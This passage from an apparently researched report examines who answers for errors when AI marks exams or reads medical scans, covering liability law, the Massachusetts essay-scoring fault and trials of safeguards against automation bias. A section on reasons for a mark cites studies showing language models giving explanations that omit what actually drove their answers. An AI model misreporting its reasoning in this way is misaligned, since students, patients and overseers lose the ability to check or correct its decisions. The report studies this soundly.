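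Image-reading programs fit this description only in part. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, but a hospital usually runs a fixed version of a program until the developer updates it. The developer can't predict which tumour the program will miss next, but can measure how many it misses, test it on different groups of patients and choose a threshold. Drug companies similarly can't predict which patient will have a rare side effect, but they can be responsible for measuring the risk and warning doctors about it.

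Doctors also keep real control, because they can read the whole image, order another test or overrule the program. Radiologists in the MASAI trial overruled it for most of the women it had labelled extra high risk. More than one party can be responsible for a missed diagnosis. A hospital may give a radiologist no time to read a scan, the radiologist may glance at it too quickly, and the developer's program may miss a type of tumour that was rare in its training data. The hospital, the radiologist and the developer could each have prevented the harm, and the fault of one does not excuse the others.

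Shared responsibility answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one, because the patient still has to find out what each party did, and the hospital and the developer hold most of the evidence. Gitau calls the question of who is accountable for AI-assisted errors philosophically and legally unresolved. If a court can't examine the software or the contract, it may hold responsible the person whose decision it can examine, so a responsibility gap can produce a moral crumple zone.

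Compensating a patient does not always require assigning blame, which avoids some of this difficulty. Sweden, where the MASAI trial took place, has a patient insurance scheme that pays for many avoidable injuries without proof that a doctor was negligent. Patients get money sooner, but other measures are still needed to make developers and hospitals fix their mistakes.

### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

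The AMA has for some time wanted liability shared differently. In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, it called for liability to be "appropriately apportioned" and for limits on what doctors owe for AI errors, saying that concern about liability made doctors hesitant to adopt AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a more specific AMA issue brief from autumn 2026, which gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts.

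In November, the AMA called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

- Doctors would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

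The first demand would help less with deference than it may appear to. If the instructions require radiologists to read the whole image independently, one who skips the unmarked areas has not used the product as intended and would lose the protection. The protection would mainly help doctors who checked properly or had no means of checking. Lawmakers could extend it to any doctor who followed the software, but this would give doctors a strong reason to defer.

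Shielding doctors from liability could also leave patients worse off. If a state protects the doctor but its courts still refuse to treat software as a product, the patient may have nobody to sue. The proposed mandatory insurance would solve part of this problem, because one large claim could otherwise bankrupt a small company. But insurance pays only when the company is liable, so it doesn't help a patient who can't prove a defect.

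The reason for the third demand is that a doctor can't freely accept or reject a tool that an employer has made compulsory. The demand also gives hospitals a reason to test a program before imposing it. Hospitals might respond by making the program officially optional while setting workloads that nobody could manage without it, so a court would need to look at how the radiologists actually worked.

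Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well their systems perform, because flaws can be hard to identify from outside. This reasoning has some merit, since a hospital may see too few cancers in a year to notice a small drop in sensitivity. But the developer may not know that the hospital has changed its X-ray equipment or threshold, so monitoring would need information from both.

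AdvaMed, the trade group for American device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation, not who should pay an injured patient, but the two are connected because without monitoring, nobody may have the records needed to tell whether a missed tumour was an isolated error or part of a pattern.

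Courts may act before lawmakers do. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was describing AI cases in general, and a developer of medical AI can still argue that a trained professional was supposed to check its product's output.

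### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has decided to make it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products put on the market after that date, while older products remain under a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was covered.

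Under the new directive, a patient has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the company presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. If a developer can foresee that busy radiologists will defer to the software and skip areas it has not marked, an instruction in the manual not to do so may not be enough to make the product safe.

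The directive also helps injured patients prove their claims. Suppose a woman's cancer was visible on a mammogram, but the software did not mark it and the radiologist missed it. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as how the program performed on similar tumours. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the program was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can challenge any of these presumptions.

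A licence that leaves the final decision to the doctor would give the developer much less protection under the directive, which does not let a company use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. The company also cannot pay the patient less because someone else, such as the radiologist, contributed to the harm. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law, but the patient does not have to wait until that is settled.

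The patient could still lose her claim against the developer. A program that finds 90% of cancers misses one in ten even when it works as expected, and a court may decide that her tumour was one of those expected misses. The developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which each country's own law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient who thinks her radiologist deferred to the software will therefore have new help in getting evidence from its developer, but may have to prove the radiologist's carelessness in the same way as before.

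## Who answers for a wrong mark

A student with a wrong mark usually wants it corrected, and an exam authority can often do that without a court case. Unlike a missed tumour, an essay doesn't get worse before someone marks it again. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and the student may also want to know why it happened.

### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS), or roughly 1 in 540. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, an article on the news site Boston.com, gives both the state's account and the school district's.

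In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' preliminary scores did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. Two of the scores seemed to be off, by one and two points. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge thought it deserved a 6. Six points is 12% to 14% of the whole English test in grades 3 to 5.

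The state education department (DESE) then heard about the problem, and the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE says the rescoring was finished in early August. It also describes a second check of how scores were distributed in randomly selected batches. That check should reveal a batch with far too many zeros, but not one where some essays are scored a point too high and others a point too low.

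A teacher found the fault, and the contractor, Cognia, corrected it. After a television station reported the fault, DESE told the public only that there had been "a technical issue". The article mentions no penalty for Cognia. Official results were not due until late September, so the wrong scores probably never reached students' final reports. In the IELTS case, where wrong results reached test-takers, the regulator fined the organisation responsible.

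Some details of the state's account are inconsistent. DESE says the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. It also credits the "discrepancy period", when districts can report problems with preliminary results. DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists that period as 6–11 August, about three weeks after the Lowell teacher spoke up.

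The teacher was also lucky to have the essays. The Office of Student Assessment Services' *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a presentation for schools, says that the early release included about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8. For the rest, a teacher would have had only a score, with no essay to check it against. The presentation also lists essays as "hand-scored", although a computer gave most of them their first score and many of them their only score.

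Rhode Island, which uses the same tests and contractor, has published more detail about the scoring. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), by Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education, identifies the software as Project Essay Grade, a descendant of the program that Ellis Page launched in 1966. An essay goes to a person if the system crashes or times out, if the essay looks off topic, or if the software's confidence in its score is in the lowest 10%. These rules could all miss an essay that the software wrongly scored zero with high confidence.

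According to the same report, no essay gets both a human and a machine score under this design. Massachusetts describes a different check, in which humans score 10% of essays a second time to compare the results. If the two states actually used the same process, Massachusetts had no direct comparison that could have exposed the fault.

### The right to challenge a mark

Massachusetts has a formal score appeal, but the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Standards for Competency Determination and Local Graduation Requirements* limits it to grade 10. The school superintendent has to file the appeal, using evidence from the student's essay and published examples of scored work. If the state's education commissioner accepts the request, two professional scorers mark the essay again, and the score can go up or down.

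Grade 10 students can appeal a score, but they need this protection least because a person already scores every one of their essays alongside the computer. Younger students have no such appeal, though only the computer scores most of their essays. They depend on their school to notice and report a problem, which worked in Lowell.

England's reviews and appeals are open to more students, and in principle most of the process would work just as well for a mark from software. A reviewer can judge whether the mark was reasonable without knowing how the software arrived at it.

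Small, consistent errors are a bigger problem. New Zealand's model, for example, scored writing slightly low on average. Reviewers would rarely call a slightly low mark unreasonable, so they would change almost none of these marks, even though the difference could cause students close to the pass mark to fail. Human examiners can be slightly harsh too, but each one marks only a small share of the answers, while a model can apply the same bias to every student in the country.

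Individual reviews are also a slow way to find a fault that affects many students. Ofqual's general conditions partly deal with this. If an appeal reveals a failure in a board's assessment process, the board has to look for other students it affected, correct or reduce the harm, and prevent a repeat. It also has to tell Ofqual promptly about events that could seriously harm students or public confidence. The board still has these duties when it hires a software company.

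Software can make it easier to find other candidates who were marked wrongly. Once an exam board knows what went wrong, it can rerun the program on every script, whereas it could not reproduce a tired examiner's mistakes. This works only if the board can still run the version that produced the marks, which was apparently not possible with New Zealand's system.

Teachers bear more of the responsibility when they mark coursework. *Using AI with confidence*, guidance from the vocational awarding body City & Guilds, holds assessors "fully accountable" for their marks and feedback even when they use AI. Students then know whom to question, but the teacher risks becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a tool that a school or college may have chosen.

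University students in England and Wales can take some complaints to an independent adjudicator, but it cannot overrule a university's academic judgement. A lecturer who has read an essay and disagrees with the student about its quality has clearly made such a judgement. If the lecturer only approved a program's score, the student could argue that nobody made an academic judgement.

### Reasons for a mark

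A student who asks "why did I get this mark?" may want a justification, which shows how the essay compares with the mark scheme, or an account of what actually produced the score. Any competent examiner can supply a justification by reading the essay, even if software marked it. An account of what produced the score matters when the student suspects that something irrelevant, such as dialect or essay length, affected the result.

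Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, compares how well different systems can supply the second kind of reason. Experts can fully trace a score only if it came from an older feature-based program. A language model may give the same answer a different mark if it marks it again.

Even feature-based programs are less transparent than they used to be. Cognia and Rhode Island say that Project Essay Grade calculates about 850 features of an essay. For each question and criterion, developers typically produce around 100 candidate models and combine the best of them into one score. An engineer could trace the arithmetic, but it would be a poor explanation of the mark for a ten-year-old or the child's parents.

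A language model can write a clear paragraph about why an essay deserved a mark of 14, but Williamson warns that the reasoning a model reports may not be the process that produced its answer. Williamson cites 2023 experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. When the correct answer to every example was "A", the models chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible arguments for A and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

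A later test by Anthropic, which Williamson also cites, gave reasoning models hints about the answer. When a hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Neither experiment involved marking, and both used models that are now old, but the same thing could easily happen with essays. The Cambridge-led study found that models tended to give longer essays higher marks, and a model might reward length while explaining the mark only by the quality of the argument.

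In *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write rationales for student essays, then compared scoring based on the rationales with scoring based on the essays. Scores based on the essays generally agreed better with human scores, although the rationales were better for identifying the rare essays that deserved a zero. A rationale therefore seems to leave out some of what a marker needs. The study did not test whether the rationales accurately described how the models scored essays.

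Human examiners can also be wrong about why they gave a mark. Pilots studied by Mosier "remembered" cues that had never appeared, and an examiner may be unaware that neat handwriting influenced a mark. But an examiner can answer follow-up questions and compare the essay with the mark scheme again. A chatbot can do something similar, but if it has already misread the essay, a second confident explanation is weak evidence that the mark was right. For an appeal, a new mark from a human examiner is more useful than a longer explanation from the same model.

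### England and New Zealand

Ofqual requires human judgement in marking, so it bans AI as the sole marker. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in important exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case. An exam board would need evidence for the particular qualification, its students and its types of question. Agreement with human marks would not be enough, since a program can match examiners' marks for the wrong reasons or copy their biases.

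The paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough. A person could mark every script a second time, mark some of them, or only watch the statistics. Marking every script again gives up much of the saving, while only watching the statistics means no person judges any individual student's work. Williamson also warns that people may be worse at checking marks than at marking, especially when most of the marks are right and the process lets them avoid thinking.

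Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that students accept standardised exams on the understanding that the results will have real value, which depends on the public believing that marking is fair. He says students must also be able to challenge their marks. Even a technically perfect system would fail his "trust test" if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for mistakes.

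That is a demanding test for any system, including the current one. Few parents could explain seeding or how boards resolve disagreements between examiners. They do understand that a trained person read the script and that another can look at it again. Bauckham's argument is therefore stronger on responsibility than on technical understanding. Trust also varies between groups. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found many students distrusted AI grading.

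Ofqual rules out marking by software alone, but New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, uses it to score the writing in most of its scripts. NZQA defends this by citing faster results and safeguards such as human marking near the pass mark and outside reviews of the system. Speed was also a reason for automating in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard that automated scoring could get results to students, parents and schools more quickly.

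Faster marking gives a student who fails more time to prepare for a resit. But a resit does not correct a wrong mark, because a student who deserved to pass still has to take the test again and may not know that the first mark was wrong.

The Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports that a New Zealand teaching union has objected to the system and warned about the risks of AI marking. The objection is strongest for the scripts that only software scores, because no marker forms an opinion of the writing. But if the software assisted teachers by showing its score beside each script, they might anchor on that score. New Zealand's human markers avoid this by working without the software's scores. The union's principle would protect students better if it meant more independent marking, and not just teachers approving what the software suggests.

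In England, one organisation runs the exam and another, Ofqual, can fine it. In New Zealand, NZQA runs both the test and the software, so students have no separate exam regulator to complain to. This makes it easy to identify the organisation responsible for a wrong mark, but harder to find an outside body that can punish it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

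This can apply to exams. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written answers and an examiner's comments on them are personal data. A mark that decides whether someone graduates would probably have a significant effect, while a score on a practice essay probably would not.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve every result. European regulators' guidance partly closes it by saying that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so routine approval is not enough. Williamson draws a similar conclusion from legal research on responsibility, arguing that if a person automatically approves an AI's decision, the AI is still the decision-maker.

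After England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust grades that teachers had estimated. The model lowered about 39% of A level grades. Ofqual argued that this was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. The government dropped the model's grades within days, after a public outcry, so no court had to decide whether their involvement was enough.

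In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank had refused the loan.

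The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency, which could explain the score, would not count as the decision-maker, and people would be left with a bank that made the final decision but could not explain the score.

The same gap could arise between a school and a marking company. Suppose a company scores final essays and teachers approve 99% of the scores without reading the work. A student could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the company made the decision, even though a teacher's name is on the result. The argument would be much weaker if the teachers marked each essay first and used the score only as a check. A court would need to know how much the teachers relied on the scores, not just how often they agreed with them. The ruling concerned credit, and courts have yet to establish how far it applies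 to education or medicine.

The UK relaxed its version of these rules in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. Organisations can now make most significant automated decisions without one of the old justifications, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

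The main obstacle for an English exam board that wanted to mark with software alone would therefore be Ofqual's rules, not data protection law. The Act could matter more in universities and private training, which have no equivalent ban. Medical scans and diagnoses are health data, so the stricter limits would normally apply to a result that software issued alone.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone has been harmed. It lists AI for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, along with systems that decide admissions or watch for cheating. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Schools and exam boards that use one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

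The Act excludes from its high-risk category some systems that do not materially influence a decision. It gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern, which resembles the quality assurance that Ofqual supports. A program that suggests the initial mark would be much less likely to qualify for the exception.

Article 14, on human oversight, explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Those people must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. But awareness may not do much, since it did not stop Skitka's students from following most of their automated aid's wrong instructions.

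An AI system also counts as high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU safety laws and needs an outside body to assess it before sale. Most image-reading software meets both conditions under the EU's medical device rules. The developer can address the AI requirements in the same assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a less demanding category within the Act, which would leave most of the detail to medical device law.

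If an education provider makes a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, the student can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient would usually have to rely on data protection law or national rules on medical information. The student's right is also limited, because the provider could describe the program's role by saying that it suggested a mark of 12 and the teacher agreed, without explaining why it suggested that mark.

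None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for systems in education and August 2027 for those in products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

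### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials keep their discretion or require meaningful human input. The policies depend on people being able to spot and correct a system's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this, showing that people defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones and struggle to judge how good a system is.

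If reviewers can't do the job, requiring them gives false reassurance. A government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the human reviewer, and the developer can say the reviewer should have caught the error. The rule then protects the organisations that chose the system, while the reviewer takes the blame. Green goes further than Elish's moral crumple zone by arguing that the promise of a reviewer can get a bad system approved.

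Green would put the burden on the institution. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

The experiments only partly support Green's premise. Greek teachers removed about half of the error in a wrong mark, but left the rest even with the right answers in front of them. Mammogram readers missed many cancers that the software had not marked, but radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected many of the software's strongest warnings. Human oversight can be useful and still achieve much less than a government claims.

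A named reviewer also does more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price note that lawmakers may want a person in the process to give reasons, to treat people with dignity or to be accountable. A student who gets an unexpected 2 can point out something the marker overlooked and ask a teacher to reread the essay. An agency's published evidence that its system is right 98% of the time doesn't help a student whose mark may be one of those it gets wrong.

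This reply works only if the reviewer has the time and power to change the result, and is willing to form an independent view. If a teacher can only repeat the software's explanation, the student can complain but has no real appeal. Appeals also help only the people who make them. Hardly any of the families affected by the 1,400 wrongly scored essays in Massachusetts could have known there was anything to complain about, and some of the scores were probably off by only a point or two.

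Green's proposal is compatible with the right to a named reviewer, because the reviewer can correct a mark that a student questions while the institution looks for errors that nobody has noticed. If Massachusetts had followed Green's approach, it would have had to test its human checks before relying on them, by planting wrong scores among real ones and showing that the checks found them.

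## Safeguards that change what the reviewer sees and when

If a test with planted errors shows that reviewers miss too many of them, a school or hospital can change when reviewers see the software's output, or how much of it they see. Most of the safeguards researchers have tried target a particular cause of deference, such as anchoring or the effort of checking. Nearly all the trials of these safeguards involved doctors or members of the public rather than markers.

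### Deciding before seeing the output

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think instead of accepting a suggestion automatically. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in about a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

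| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much better with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

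Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a missed tumour matters more than a false alarm.

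People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to be more willing to accept the extra effort these designs require.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues ran a similar test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers with the image. The other gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

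The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer after seeing that the AI disagreed. A reviewer's first answer can apparently be an anchor too. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better overall, despite following some of its mistakes.

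The radiologists took no longer when they decided before seeing the software's output, probably because they had to examine the X-ray either way. Teachers could lose much more time, because they would have to mark every essay themselves first. FeedbackWriter's teaching assistants said they worked in this order, and they saved no time.

No published test has had markers decide on a mark before seeing an AI's. Older exam research on hiding a first examiner's mark suggests that deciding first would reduce anchoring, but not necessarily make the final mark more accurate.

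In the reverse order, the software gives its opinion first and a person reviews it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with second readers who read after a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had lower specificity at the threshold the researchers chose.

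### Alerts after a normal reading

Software can also withhold its result until the doctor has called a scan normal, and raise an alert only if it has detected an abnormality. The software's result then can't anchor the doctor's first reading, and the alert gives the doctor a second chance to catch something they missed.

The largest test of this is PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women followed at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use Vara's viewer for that examination. The examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

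| AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All | 260,739 |
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Radiologists rejected just over half the alerts, so they were not accepting every alert automatically. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

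After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was lower in the AI group, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, but the difference could be due to chance. In situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the roughly one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and some of them might never have caused harm.

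The adjustment matters a great deal because the unadjusted detection rates were only about 8% apart. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and some radiologists chose their viewer after seeing the software's assessment in the worklist. They read the mammograms labelled "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. This moved cancers into the control group and made the AI group's detection rate look too low. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

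### Cancers among scans labelled normal

Radiologists in PRAIM could see the software's "normal" label before they read the mammogram, unlike the alert. The software gave this label to 154,891 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such a label may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

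The control group allows a rough check on whether the label also caused omission errors. The software assessed that group's mammograms too, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among those rated normal in the AI group, but they found 20. The label may therefore have led radiologists to miss up to 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

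However, the switching between viewers could explain some or all of this gap. The AI group's radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose mammograms the software rated normal (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were accepting the normal rating without checking. But they read these mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor an alert. Examinations involving the alert took a median of 99 seconds, but there were too few of them to add much to the total workload.

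Nobody yet knows how many cancers the software and both radiologists missed. The study's follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, and the researchers expect to need two to three years. That longer follow-up should also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

### A similar check for liver lesions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, tested a program called LiON on CT scans from 10,333 patients in routine care. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a radiologist read each scan without the AI while the program assessed it separately. If they disagreed, a senior radiologist or an expert panel decided.

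The process found 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, or about one extra cancer for every 690 patients. It led to 37 amended reports. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) describes the 15 malignant lesions as metastases (cancers that had spread from elsewhere in the body) averaging about 1 cm across, and reports that the findings changed these patients' treatment.

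Every patient in the trial had the AI check, so the trial can't show how many of these lesions a second radiologist would have found. It also can't show whether the patients lived longer. In a separate test, doctors' reading time fell by 27% when they read with LiON's help. A check that starts with an unaided reading would lose that time saving.

Safeguards of this type work only when the person and the software make different mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that settling disagreements cannot correct errors that the AI and human readers share. This could be a particular problem in marking, where many programs learn from examiners' marks. An exam board could still alert examiners after they enter a mark far from the program's, but nobody has published a test of how examiners respond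 to such alerts.

### Confidence scores, heat maps and explanations

Some designs give reviewers more information about an output to help them judge when to doubt it. Conti and colleagues recommend explainable AI as one remedy for bias in breast imaging, but most experiments have found that this approach offers little protection against wrong outputs.

A confidence score helps only if the reviewer knows how much weight to give it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the AI's explanation and, whenever it was unsure, how confident it was. They did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw a probability for every finding, and often changed their assessments in the wrong direction when the probability was near the middle of the scale.

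Heat maps have a similar record. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if it also showed a heat map of the features it had used. The 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

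Highlighting part of an image can make doctors more willing to agree with AI advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with AI advice, accompanied by either highlighting of the relevant area or a comparison with typical past cases. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with the comparison. Doctors also accepted the advice faster with highlighting.

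*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* offers a reason for these results, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch. In the study, people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and overreliance fell when the maze was hard but the explanation was easy to check.

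By this argument, an essay-marking program should help a teacher more by highlighting the sentence that contains a factual mistake than by writing a paragraph about the essay's overall quality. Explanations are a weak defence against omission errors, because an explanation of a finding cannot point to something the software overlooked.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong outputs, when people treat an explanation as a sign that the software is competent and don't examine its content. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this seems to have happened. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent text from a language model could sound more certain than it should, but found no study that had tested this directly. The trial of explanations that Goulas and colleagues planned could provide the first good evidence from marking.

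### Withholding uncertain outputs

Developers can set a program to hide its output when its confidence is low, a method called selective prediction. The reviewer then can't defer to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The method assumes that a reviewer who gets no output will decide as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and treated hospital patients with breathing problems. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% with wrong AI predictions. It recovered to 64% when the system hid those predictions and notified the clinicians that it had.

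However, clinicians made different mistakes when the AI hid some of its predictions. They missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. A patient could have more than one condition, and the AI hid its predictions for only some of them. If it predicted pneumonia and gave no prediction for heart failure, a clinician may have focused on the pneumonia and forgotten to assess the heart. The researchers suggest that conditions shown on the screen come to mind more easily.

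Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this effect, so training might prevent it. But a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

PRAIM's software also withheld uncertain outputs, leaving about 39% of the AI group's mammograms with neither a "normal" label nor a suspicious rating. PRAIM's radiologists judged the whole mammogram, so they were less likely to forget a condition absent from the software's output. They may still have inferred something from the missing label, since they knew the software labelled most mammograms normal.

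### Keeping the output on file

Reviewers may behave differently if they know that others can later see where they disagreed with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. In three of the sessions, they saw what they thought were AI results, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong.

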